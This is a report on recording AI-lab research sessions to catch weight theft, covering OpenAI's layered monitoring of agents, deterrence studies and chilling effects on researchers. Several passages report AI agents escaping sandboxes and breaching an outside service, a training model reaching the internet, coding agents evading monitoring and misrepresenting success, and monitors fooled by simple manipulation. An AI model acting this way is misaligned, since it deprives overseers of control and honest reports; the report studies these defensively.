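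A fellow researcher can read the code but may judge a friend too leniently or a rival too harshly, and would see a rival's unfinished ideas. If the laboratory splits the 750 hours for a 1 per cent sample among its 200 researchers, each spends less than four hours a year on review. With random assignment, someone in a team of ten has only a 4.5 per cent chance of being reviewed by a teammate. But every researcher would then see other teams' sessions, which defeats the purpose of keeping projects apart.

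A rotating panel limits the number of people who see recordings. In the example laboratory, one security analyst could work with two researchers from different teams, who serve for three months and step aside when they know the recorded person well. Eight researchers a year would then see other people's sessions, instead of 200. If the two researchers read every alert, each would spend about 83 hours per term. If the analyst first dismissed nine in ten alerts by checking approvals and transfers, each would spend about eight hours. Because the analyst might dismiss a real theft of a steering vector, the panel should also read some of the dismissed cases.

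A short statement of purpose for each session would help both kinds of reviewer. For the debugging session described at the start, the researcher might have written: "Find out why this week's checkpoint writes worse summaries. Expect to keep plots and under 100 MB of activations." She could add a sentence if the work changed direction. At 30 seconds a session, writing these statements would take each researcher about four hours a year.

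An analyst who doesn't understand the code can still compare a researcher's statement about a session with the transfer log and ask about any specific mismatch. A match is only weak evidence that the session was legitimate, because a thief can also write a plausible statement.

### OpenAI's automated reviewers

OpenAI has published a detailed account of how AI systems can do the first reading of recorded sessions. Its system monitors AI agents, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a way to review human researchers' notebooks. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a March 2026 version that read the agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes the new system.

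The first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's activations for worrying patterns as it works. Probes need little compute, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, which produces many false alarms. OpenAI is still finding out whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the next stage a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag. If the probes flagged 2 per cent of activity, the next stage would receive about 7 per cent of the total, most of it from the random sample.

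A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). Internal Codex sessions and training runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer model checks these sessions and runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

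If the reviewer model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses a security investigator to look for cases that need intervention and an alignment investigator to look for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. The most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

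Such monitoring is practical but takes extra computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate from August that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The design described in October limits the total by using little computing in the first stage and more in the later ones.

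### How well it has worked

OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

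The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI ran it on its own system and has published no independent check. It also already knew what the agents had done when it expanded the monitoring. In July, its monitors for misbehaviour had not been running on those evaluations, so much of the improvement may come from switching them on. The benefit would also depend on someone being at work to read the alert.

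A real incident in September is better evidence of how quickly monitors and reviewers can respond. A model in training exploited a configuration mistake to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. Even 18 minutes would be too slow to protect the example laboratory's weights, because about two-thirds of the checkpoint would already have left at 10 gigabits per second.

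Neither result shows how often the monitors miss something. OpenAI has published no numerical detection rates, and outsiders are more likely to hear about incidents the monitors catch than ones they miss. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an older version of the system for three weeks in July and August. They found weaknesses that could let an agent avoid review. They also found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as still poorly understood.

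### Reviewing people instead of agents

OpenAI can read an agent's activations and often its reasoning. A human researcher's session contains neither, so the reviewer model has less evidence and no equivalent of probes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. A researcher who plans to steal model weights is unlikely to write that in a notebook, so a reviewer of human sessions has to rely on the researcher's actions and stated purpose.

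Misbehaviour also appears to be far more common among agents than among researchers. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. If 2 per cent of sessions were bad, a detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would be right in about 65 per cent of its alerts. If one in 100,000 researcher sessions involved theft, the same detector would be right in about 0.09 per cent of its alerts. A detector's good record with agents is therefore little guide to how many innocent researchers it would accuse.

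Stopping an agent is also simpler than suspending a person. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes OpenAI's Control Room, which gives each research task an identifier. The software running the model requests permission from the Control Room before generating a response. A monitoring model can trigger a halt, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If the Control Room fails, it blocks every model request that depends on it. A false alarm wastes some of OpenAI's computing time and delays the work.

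At 10 gigabits per second, 44 gigabytes, or about 2 per cent of the checkpoint, could leave in 35 seconds. The example laboratory's software can pause a researcher's transfers, and the reviewer can then ask her for an explanation and check it against the logs. People should make any decision about her, since a researcher who loses access over a false alarm also loses the trust of her colleagues.

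### Mistakes and manipulation

An AI reviewer can misread an unusual but legitimate session, as Uber's system did when agents analysed large bodies of code. It can also give too much weight to an innocent-sounding explanation. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitors can miss misbehaviour when they have little evidence besides the AI's own reasoning. Notebook comments and statements of purpose pose a similar risk because the person under review writes them.

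Diario TI reports that a METR researcher tested part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March 2026 and found that very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors. Anthropic's monitors are weaker models than the ones they monitor, and using a stronger model may help. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two other versions of GPT-5.6, though part of the difference came from tuning the instructions for Sol.

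The laboratory can protect an AI reviewer by having it treat everything in a session as evidence, never as instructions. The laboratory should also give the reviewer the storage and network logs, which the researcher can't write to. If the researcher's comment in the notebook describes a small test but the storage log shows a full read and the network log shows a large transfer, the reviewer should give the comment little weight. A second reviewer built on a different model might catch some of the first one's mistakes, although two models can share a weakness.

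People should read a random sample of the sessions that the AI has cleared, and should see the original records as well as the AI's summary. If they saw only the summary, a persuasive one could lead them to make the same mistake as the AI.

The laboratory also has to judge the whole chain of reviewers, because a later stage can discard a case that an earlier one flagged correctly. Suppose the AI reader flags 90 per cent of thefts, an automated investigator passes on 80 per cent of those, and the panel recognises 70 per cent of the thefts that reach it. Together they would catch about half of all thefts.

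## Whether recording deters misconduct

A chain of reviewers may catch only about half of all thefts, so recording would be much more useful if it also discouraged people from trying. Field studies have found that monitoring reduces some kinds of workplace misconduct, but those studies covered petty theft, invented donations and snooping on patients. Stealing model weights differs from these in what the thief stands to gain.

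### Chance of detection, penalty and gain

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison. A person refrains from misconduct when

p × L > G

where *p* is the chance of detection as that person sees it, *L* is what detection would cost them, and *G* is what they would gain.

Suppose a researcher at the example laboratory would pay $500 to see another team's unreleased results, and losing his job would cost him $200,000. He will not look if he thinks the chance of being caught is above 1 in 400. Now suppose someone offers him $5 million for a checkpoint, and he puts the cost of the likely prison sentence and lost career at $2 million. Even certain detection would not deter him if it came after he had delivered the weights. Detection in time to stop the transfer might, because he would then face the punishment without getting the $5 million.

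In this model, a 1 per cent chance of a $200,000 penalty deters as well as a 10 per cent chance of a $20,000 penalty, because the expected penalty is $2,000 in both cases. An employer could therefore save money by monitoring little and punishing hard, a strategy that the economist Gary Becker described in 1968. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a study of theft in restaurants, repeats an older observation that firms seldom do this.

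They also add a term, *M*, for how bad a person would feel about stealing even if nobody could catch them. The condition becomes p × L + M > G. Most researchers presumably wouldn't steal a checkpoint even from an unguarded server, because *M* alone exceeds *G*. Recording can't make these researchers more honest, but it could make them less honest if being watched makes them feel less responsible for their conduct.

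### Recordings that nobody reads

Because *p* is a belief, unread recordings can deter people only until staff work out that nobody reads them.

Suppose a researcher knows that the laboratory records her sessions but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that anyone reviews them. If someone does, she expects each breach of the rules to have a 10 per cent chance of coming to light, so her overall estimate is 5 per cent. Every breach that passes without comment makes her more doubtful. By Bayes' rule, after *n* unnoticed breaches she should put the chance that anyone reviews the recordings at

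0.5 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5)

After ten breaches this is 26 per cent. Her estimate of the chance of detection next time has fallen to 2.6 per cent, and after 20 breaches it is 1.1 per cent. Her estimate could fall faster if she talked to colleagues, because ten teammates who have each broken a rule once and tell each other what happened have the same evidence as one person who has broken it ten times.

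A single warning from the security team would reverse all of this. Unread recordings never lead to a warning, so she would know that somebody is reading them, and her estimate would return to 10 per cent. A laboratory that wants its recordings to deter people should therefore respond to small breaches, even trivial ones, and let staff know that it does.

### Call centres and restaurants

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) provides the cleanest test of the "rational cheater" model, in which employees shirk when the benefit exceeds the cost. The experiment varied monitoring in telephone call centres, where some workers reported donations that nobody had promised. A significant fraction of workers behaved as the model predicts, inventing fewer donations when the risk of an audit was higher, but others did not respond. A laboratory should expect the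 same mixture, and those who don't respond will include both people who would never cheat and people whom audits don't deter.

Pierce and colleagues did not run an experiment, but they had far more data. They studied 392 restaurants from five chains in 38 American states between March 2010 and February 2012. All of them installed Restaurant Guard, software from the supplier NCR that searches sales records for signs of theft by waiters and bartenders. In the most common trick, a customer pays cash for a drink, and the waiter moves the drink to a new customer's bill and pockets the money. Each week the software sent managers a report naming the people responsible for the most blatant cases.

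The comparison is fairly convincing for two reasons. Installation dates depended mainly on the installers' travel schedule, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that had the software with similar ones still waiting for it. NCR also ran the same detection rules over older sales records, so the researchers could measure theft before installation, when managers knew nothing about it, in the same way as afterwards.

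Detected theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22 per cent. The whole decline came from waiters who stayed in their jobs, so it did not depend on replacing dishonest staff with honest ones. The 2015 published version of *Cleaning House* also attributes the results mainly to changed behaviour.

Managers seem to have rarely fired anyone, because training a replacement was expensive and the reports implicated a large share of their staff. Most appear to have announced the software or let word of it get out. In terms of the model, they raised *p* sharply but mostly only threatened to impose *L*, and theft still fell.

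The effect grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, which counts against the idea that staff were only reacting to something new. However, some restaurants had no data for the third month, so the later figure describes a slightly different group. Three months may also be too short for waiters to learn whether their managers ever act on the reports.

About 78 per cent of detectable theft continued. The software was designed to report only cases that a waiter could not innocently explain, and staff who learned what it flagged could have switched to other ways of stealing. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 per cent, which makes widespread switching less likely. Either waiters put more effort into selling once stealing paid less, or the software stopped much more theft than it could detect.

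A laboratory could copy this design for common breaches. If it already keeps transfer logs, it could count how often researchers copied checkpoints to unapproved servers in the year before it announced session recording and in the year after, using the same rule for both. It could also start recording some teams earlier than others. The method would not work for theft. At one theft a year, the laboratory would need nearly 300 years of data with recording, and as many without, to have a good chance of detecting a 22 per cent drop.

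### A warning e-mail at a hospital

Hospitals are a closer comparison to AI research than restaurants are, because their access logs resemble a laboratory's. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre from January to July 2018. The centre's monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating. That night, 219 of them received an e-mail saying that the centre had identified the access, knew of no work-related purpose for it, and considered unauthorised access a privacy violation. The other 225 received no e-mail.

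| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The difference is very large for something as simple as an e-mail. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warned employees stopped without first seeing a colleague punished. The trial can't show whether they feared punishment later or the e-mail simply reminded them that what they were doing was wrong.

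The same software monitored everyone, but two in five of the unwarned employees repeated their misconduct. Monitoring staff without contacting them seems to have left a good deal of misconduct in place, as the calculation about unread recordings suggests.

The result warrants caution. Jiang and colleagues describe the trial as non-randomised but also say that the centre chose the warned employees at random. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and so has an interest in the result. Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation. Most of these employees were probably following the illness of somebody they knew, a narrow temptation that may be unusually easy to give up.

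Everyone in the trial had also broken the rule once before, so the result concerns second offences. Preventing these is useful when the cause is carelessness or curiosity. If 50 researchers a year copied a checkpoint to an unapproved server inside the laboratory, then at the hospital's rates about 20 would do so again without a warning and one would with a warning. Preventing a second theft of the same checkpoint does almost no good, because the thief already has it.

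### Asking people what they would do

Surveys are cheaper than trials and much more common in this field. Researchers typically ask employees how closely they think their employer monitors them, how certain they are that it would punish a violation, and whether they intend to follow the rules. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a survey of this kind from one medical centre in Taiwan. Staff's intention to comply depended less on how certain they thought punishment was when they perceived more monitoring.

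One reading is that monitoring and the certainty of punishment partly replace each other, so people who already feel watched don't need a second reason to behave. Another is that staff who feel heavily watched resent it, and threats of punishment then deter them less. The paper leans towards the second. It advises hospitals to tell employees about the monitoring, limit it to what security requires, and make it as unintrusive as possible.

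The larger problem is that the survey measured only what people said they intended to do. People who plan to break a rule have good reason to say they will follow it, and people who sincerely mean to follow it may give in when a neighbour turns up in the emergency ward. The survey also used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach. Because it measured beliefs and intentions at the same time, it can't establish that the beliefs caused the intentions. A survey about weight theft would be weaker still, since the one researcher in 200 who planned to steal weights would be the least likely to answer honestly.

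### Evidence that monitoring makes things worse

If recording only ever raised *p*, it could do no worse than fail. Several studies suggest that it can also increase misconduct.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pools the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. Across the eleven samples with data on counterproductive behaviour, 2,815 people in total, monitored employees reported slightly more of it (correlation 0.09, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16). Such behaviour ranges from working slowly and browsing the web to humiliating colleagues. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.09 would roughly correspond to 54.5 per cent of the monitored half misbehaving more than the typical employee, compared with 45.5 per cent of the unmonitored half.

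This is weak evidence against deterrence. All the measurements came from the employees or their co-workers. Only one study took place in a laboratory, and most field studies in the meta-analysis compared existing groups or correlated survey answers. Employers may monitor more where staff already misbehave. Siegel and colleagues added this outcome after a reviewer suggested it, so it was not part of their registered plan.

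The true effects also varied a lot around the average, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.16 between studies. If they follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less misconduct in about 29 per cent of settings, and the call centres and restaurants could easily be among them.

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for the increase. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, they describe two studies in which monitored employees were substantially more likely to cheat on a test, steal equipment or work slowly on purpose. They think monitoring makes people unconsciously feel that someone else is responsible for their conduct. Thiel told Brink News that his team found a strong correlation between monitoring and such behaviour, which he attributes to a loss of agency. The meta-analysis includes an earlier paper by Thiel and colleagues,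 so the two findings are not fully independent.

In the model, this idea is represented by a fall in *M*, the moral cost. Suppose a researcher would gain $300 from using the laboratory's AI chips for a private project. Without recording, he refrains because the moral cost to him is $350. Recording lowers that to $150 but creates a 5 per cent chance of a reprimand he would pay $2,000 to avoid, which adds $100. The total is now $250, less than his gain, so he goes ahead. If the act would lose him a job worth $200,000, the same 5 per cent chance would add $10,000, which far outweighs the $200 fall in moral cost. If the numbers are anything like this, recording could slightly increase petty rule-breaking while still discouraging serious misconduct.

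Misconduct can also shift from monitored activities to unmonitored ones. Pierce and colleagues cite research on corruption in which stricter checks on one kind of wrongdoing were followed by more of another, but also a study of teachers in which attendance checks had no such side effect. A laboratory that records notebooks and counts only the breaches in them could therefore overestimate the benefit of recording.

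More recent work hasn't settled the question. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) reviews several lines of research and finds that monitoring has a roughly neutral effect on performance overall, possibly because opposing effects cancel out. That finding doesn't show whether monitoring deters misconduct, because an employer could deter theft without getting any more work done.

On balance, the restaurant and hospital results deserve more weight than the correlations, because those studies measured what people did and compared monitored or warned staff with a reasonable control group. But the monitoring they examined was aimed at one clear offence. Recording every keystroke is much broader and may provoke more of the reaction that Thiel describes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version of a meta-analysis by Ravid, White and colleagues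 (2020), found that employers who monitor more openly and less invasively can expect better attitudes from staff. Openness is also necessary for deterrence, because a recording can't deter staff who don't know about it.

### Which insiders would respond

All this evidence comes from people who stole a few dollars or satisfied their curiosity, so how far it applies to a laboratory depends on the insider.

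| Insider | Closest evidence | Likely effect of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Curious researcher | Hospital trial | Large, if someone responds to breaches |
| Careless researcher | Hospital trial, loosely | Moderate, mostly through reminders |
| Researcher about to leave | Restaurants, loosely | Smaller, since losing the job no longer matters |
| Person whom a state pays or threatens | None | Probably small |
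| Intruder using a stolen account | None | None through fear of losing a job |
| AI agent | None in studies of employees | Unknown |

A researcher who opens another team's checkpoint out of curiosity is much like a nurse who opens a neighbour's medical record. Both have little to gain and a valuable job to lose, so believing that someone checks is probably enough to deter them.

Careless researchers don't weigh gains against penalties, because they don't think they are doing anything wrong, so recording alone gives them little reason to change. If a researcher leaves a copy of a checkpoint on a spare server, messaging them the same evening to ask why it is there would probably work better, and would also get the copy deleted.

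Departing researchers are harder to deter. Dismissal is no threat to someone with a signed contract elsewhere, which leaves lawsuits and prosecution as deterrents. In the restaurants, waiters with a record of theft were more likely than others to quit after the software arrived, apparently by choice. Their departure ended the problem for the restaurant, but a researcher who leaves because of the recording could take a checkpoint with him. A laboratory that introduces recording should therefore watch outgoing transfers especially closely in the first months.

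The earlier cases involving engineers are consistent with this, though they can't prove it. Each week that Google missed Ding's uploads may have made the next upload feel safer. If xAI's allegations are true, its monitoring software did not deter Li in the days before he resigned. These cases are a biased sample, however, because they exclude anyone whom monitoring did deter.

A person working for a state may gain more and face a smaller penalty. Suppose the recruiter offers $5 million and a home in a country that won't extradite him. If being caught would then be only as bad for him as losing $100,000, even certain detection would deter only people who would have sold the weights for less than that. Someone whose family is under threat isn't deciding based on money. Recording might give her a believable reason to tell the recruiter she can't do it, but nobody has tested this.

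Recording may do more good earlier in the process. In Nevo's account, a recruiter begins with small favours. If an employee hands over one harmless file and the security team asks her about it, she learns that someone reads the logs while *G* is still small and she can still back out. If nobody asks, she learns that she can hand over a file without being questioned.

An intruder with a stolen account has no job at the laboratory to lose and may live abroad, so the penalties that discourage employees don't deter him. A warning e-mail could still be useful for detection because it would go to the account's real owner, who would know that she had not opened the file. This would work only if the intruder did not also control her e-mail.

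Studies of waiters and nurses can't show whether AI agents respond to being watched. An agent has no salary or liberty to lose, so *L* has no obvious meaning for it. It may still act differently when its instructions or surroundings indicate that its session is recorded. Some of the coding agents that Zhang studied evaded monitoring, which suggests that agents can react to oversight without behaving better. A laboratory could test its own agents by giving them the same task with and without a notice that it records the session. If they broke fewer rules with the notice, the notice would have deterred misconduct, but the records would make the agents look more trustworthy than they are when they believe nobody is recording.

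## Effects on researchers' work and candour

Recording deters misconduct by making people think about who might later see what they did. The same thought can produce a chilling effect, in which people give up legitimate activity because they are or may be watched. At an AI laboratory, recording could make researchers explore less, write less openly, move their work elsewhere or leave. These harms have different causes, and a laboratory would need different data to detect each one.

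| Possible harm | How recording could cause it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Less exploratory work | Researchers avoid ideas that might look foolish or suspicious | Recorded teams start fewer small test jobs than teams still waiting for recording |
| Less candid notes and messages | Researchers write with the reviewer in mind | Fewer written accounts of failed experiments, though as many experiments fail |
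| Work moved to unrecorded places | Researchers prefer to work where nobody is watching | Notebook activity falls but use of AI chips doesn't |
| Departures | Researchers resent the recording or prefer a freer employer | Resignations rise more in recorded teams than in the others |

A laboratory has to collect these figures before it starts recording. It will have no code logs from that period, so it must rely on records it already keeps for other reasons, such as job scheduler logs.

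The evidence below comes from factory workers, Wikipedia readers and staff at Meta. None of it measures how recording affects researchers who open protected checkpoints.

### Less exploratory work

The researcher in the debugging example ran forty-odd cells that she later overwrote. Some were probably bad guesses. If she expected a stranger to read them all, she might try only the guesses she could defend.

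The best evidence for this comes from a mobile phone factory in southern China. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, placed three students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. The other workers soon taught them faster methods, and told them to switch back to the official ones whenever a manager came into sight. For example, workers were supposed to put bar-code stickers on circuit boards and then scan each board. They preferred to scan the stickers while they were still on the roll, which one student judged ten times easier. The factory paid a flat rate, so the workers earned nothing extra from these methods. They hid the methods to avoid having to explain themselves or getting into trouble.

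Bernstein then ran an experiment based on a worker's suggestion. He had curtains put around two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, for five months. The other 28 line-shifts stayed in view. Output behind the curtains rose from 216 to 240 faultless devices an hour, while output on the other lines hardly changed (219 before and 218 after). Estimates of the gain from his statistical models ranged from 14.5 to 24.9 devices an hour, or about 7 to 12 per cent.

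The increase in output is unlikely to have come from workers trying harder because they knew they were being studied. Output also rose on the night shift, whose workers thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. However, the experiment had only two curtained lines, in one factory.

The workers credited the gain about equally to three changes. They could fix temporary problems without an outsider objecting, they could try new methods before having to justify them, and they lost less time to interruptions and to hiding what they did. The students counted 16 new methods the workers tried in the first week.

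Some of the factory findings would carry over to a laboratory better than others. Recording doesn't interrupt researchers, so ending it would save them little time. They also have no official method to depart from, and a security reviewer has no reason to object to a strange experiment. The laboratory would resemble the factory much more if a researcher's own manager could watch the recordings, because the factory's workers hid their methods mainly from people who could criticise how they did their jobs. A laboratory should therefore probably keep line managers out of the archive.

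The factory still monitored the lines behind the curtains. Its computers reported each line's output and quality, and engineers came when a line stopped. A laboratory could similarly watch checkpoint reads and outgoing transfers closely, and open the code log only when it has a reason.

Surveys and experiments in other workplaces point to small average effects. Siegel and colleagues pooled 70 samples in all in the meta-analysis that the previous section used for misconduct. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (correlation −0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). The meta-analysis did not cover creativity. Ravid and colleagues found no gain in performance when employers monitored without an explicit purpose. In the review *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein observes that management research has looked at observation almost entirely from the observer's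 side, which may be one reason there is so little research on what the observed person stops doing.

If recording reduced the output of the example laboratory's 200 researchers by even 5 per cent, the laboratory would lose the equivalent of ten people's work. By comparison, reviewing 1,000 alerts a year takes less than a fifth of one person's time. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but a laboratory that counts only reviewers' hours could easily overlook a larger loss of researchers' work.

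### Topics that people avoid

People may also avoid particular subjects. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet users' data on a large scale. In a 2016 paper, Penney examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He analysed monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 articles matching a US government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack".

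Average views fell 19 per cent, from about 2.78 million a month to 2.25 million. Other changes over those 32 months could have affected the averages, so Penney also fitted a trend to the months before and after, and found an immediate drop of about 34 per cent. Views were unusually high in two months because fighting in Gaza sent readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the immediate drop was 24 per cent.

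How long the effect lasted is less certain. Views kept rising after the drop at about the same rate as before if the Hamas article is included, but if it is excluded, a rise of about 41,000 views a month became a fall of about 26,000 a month. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on excluding one of the 48 articles, though there is a good reason to exclude it.

Penney had no true control group, because the surveillance could affect anyone online. He used other articles, including the most popular ones, as a rough comparison. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), their average answer was 2.62, which was noticeably higher than their other ratings but below the middle of the scale.

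The Wikipedia readers in Penney's study could skip an article on dirty bombs without consequence. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to build one has a stronger reason to carry on, because she can't do her job if she avoids the subject. But she also knows that the laboratory can see her name beside every prompt. Penney's readers were reacting to sudden news about a distant agency, whereas researchers might get used to a recorder that runs every day.

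### Notes written for the reviewer

Researchers depend on each other's honest notes. A comment such as "this result is probably a bug, don't use it in the launch report" can save a colleague a week of work, but it might embarrass its writer or the company if an outsider read it. A researcher who expects a reviewer to read the notebook may leave the comment out.

Something similar happened in the factory Bernstein studied. Each line had a whiteboard showing its hourly output. One student noticed that a colleague wrote 240 every hour without looking at the computer that held the real count. Another worker explained that managers came over to complain whenever the figure missed the target. After the curtains went up, the workers moved the whiteboard outside, where it kept showing smooth figures. They put the real figures on screens inside because they wanted accurate information but didn't want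 managers to read it.

Researchers could also become less candid in the short statements of purpose that a laboratory might request for each session. If frank statements lead to questions and bland ones don't, most researchers will soon write "routine debugging". The laboratory could check for this by comparing statements from the first month with those from a year later. It could also reward frankness by closing an alert quickly when the researcher had predicted the unusual activity in the statement.

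### Work that moves elsewhere

In the factory, workers acted as lookouts and sent surplus helpers away from the line before a visit. One student counted 17 people at 13 stations meant for one person each. Although managers could see the whole floor, they had a wrong idea of how the work got done.

Researchers can do some work outside recorded sessions without any risk to the weights. They might sketch an idea on paper, discuss it at lunch or try it first on a small public model. It is much worse if someone copies part of a protected model to another machine to work unobserved, because recording would then have led to the stray copies that centralising checkpoints was supposed to prevent.

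Suppose the example laboratory's researchers ran 27 million cells in one year and 20 million in the next, while their use of AI chips stayed the same. They may have moved work out of the notebooks, or they may have handed more of it to AI agents or overnight jobs. The job scheduler's log could help distinguish these explanations. Asking the researchers would help too, provided that an honest answer doesn't get them into trouble.

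### Employees recorded at Meta

Some first-hand accounts come from people who build software at Meta. In April 2026, the company told its US employees that a program would record what they did at work. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, the program logged keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and took periodic screenshots. It covered a list of work applications, including e-mail, chat and VS Code, a code editor. Meta wanted the data to teach its AI models how people use computers, and said it would not use the data for anything else.

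An engineering manager replied that this made them "super uncomfortable" and asked how to opt out. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, answered that nobody could on a company laptop, and staff responded with more than 100 angry and surprised emoji, according to *Meta’s embrace of AI is making its employees miserable* in The Indian Express.

By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against Meta's tracking of its workers' keystrokes. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. About 2 per cent of Meta's roughly 78,000 employees signed, but the program covered only those in the US, and some who objected may have been afraid to sign.

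A laboratory could not let a researcher pause all recording while she had a protected checkpoint open, because 30 minutes can be long enough to copy the whole checkpoint. It could let her pause the screen video while it kept logging reads and transfers.

Later in June, Meta told staff that any employee had been able to open the collected data. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data included people's full AI prompts, private conversations and performance data. Bosworth had promised tight control of the data. Meta paused the program and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data. *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (Jacobs) quotes an employee who saw no malicious access but found the broken promise "super frustrating". In September, Business Standard's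 *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended the program after the protests and the leak.

An employee who had kept frank remarks out of her messages since April would have had good reason to feel vindicated. A laboratory that promises that only a few reviewers will see its recordings asks staff for the same trust. One leak could make them much less candid, even if nobody misused the files.

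The Meta accounts contain less information about departures. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) describes unhappiness over surveillance and job losses. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs that spring and moved another 7,000 people to new roles. Some staff were looking for work elsewhere, and others hoped Meta would lay them off with severance pay. These reports don't show how many would have stayed if Meta had cut the jobs but recorded nothing.

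Even a laboratory with no layoffs would struggle to measure whether recording makes researchers leave. If 20 of its 200 researchers normally leave each year and 26 leave in the first year of recording, departures have risen by 30 per cent, but 26 or more would leave by chance in about one year in ten even if the underlying rate had not changed. Exit interviews would be more informative, though people who are leaving may soften what they say because they want a good reference.

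### The dispute over openness at OpenAI

Some employees of AI companies have complained of too little security. In November 2026, Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that staff had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The five said some staff came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

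Their main worry was how much each employee could see. OpenAI stored most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the large repository contains no model weights. The company has since strengthened its defences, and one of Reuters' sources said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

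AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Security can also slow development. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a close race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His remark describes the companies' priorities and doesn't measure how much security slows development.

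The dispute concerns who may read what. Reuters' account doesn't mention recording researchers' sessions, but recording would give a laboratory an alternative to restricting access. Closing a project to other teams certainly stops them from learning from it, whereas leaving it open and logging who reads it might discourage a few readers. For someone who values an academic culture, logging may well be the smaller loss. It would also protect the project less, because people could still read it and use what they learned.

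### Safety researchers

Unlike other researchers, those who test models for dangerous behaviour routinely ask a model for help with a weapon, train it to deceive or remove its refusals to see what it can do. A reviewer looking for alarming activity will find it in their sessions every day.

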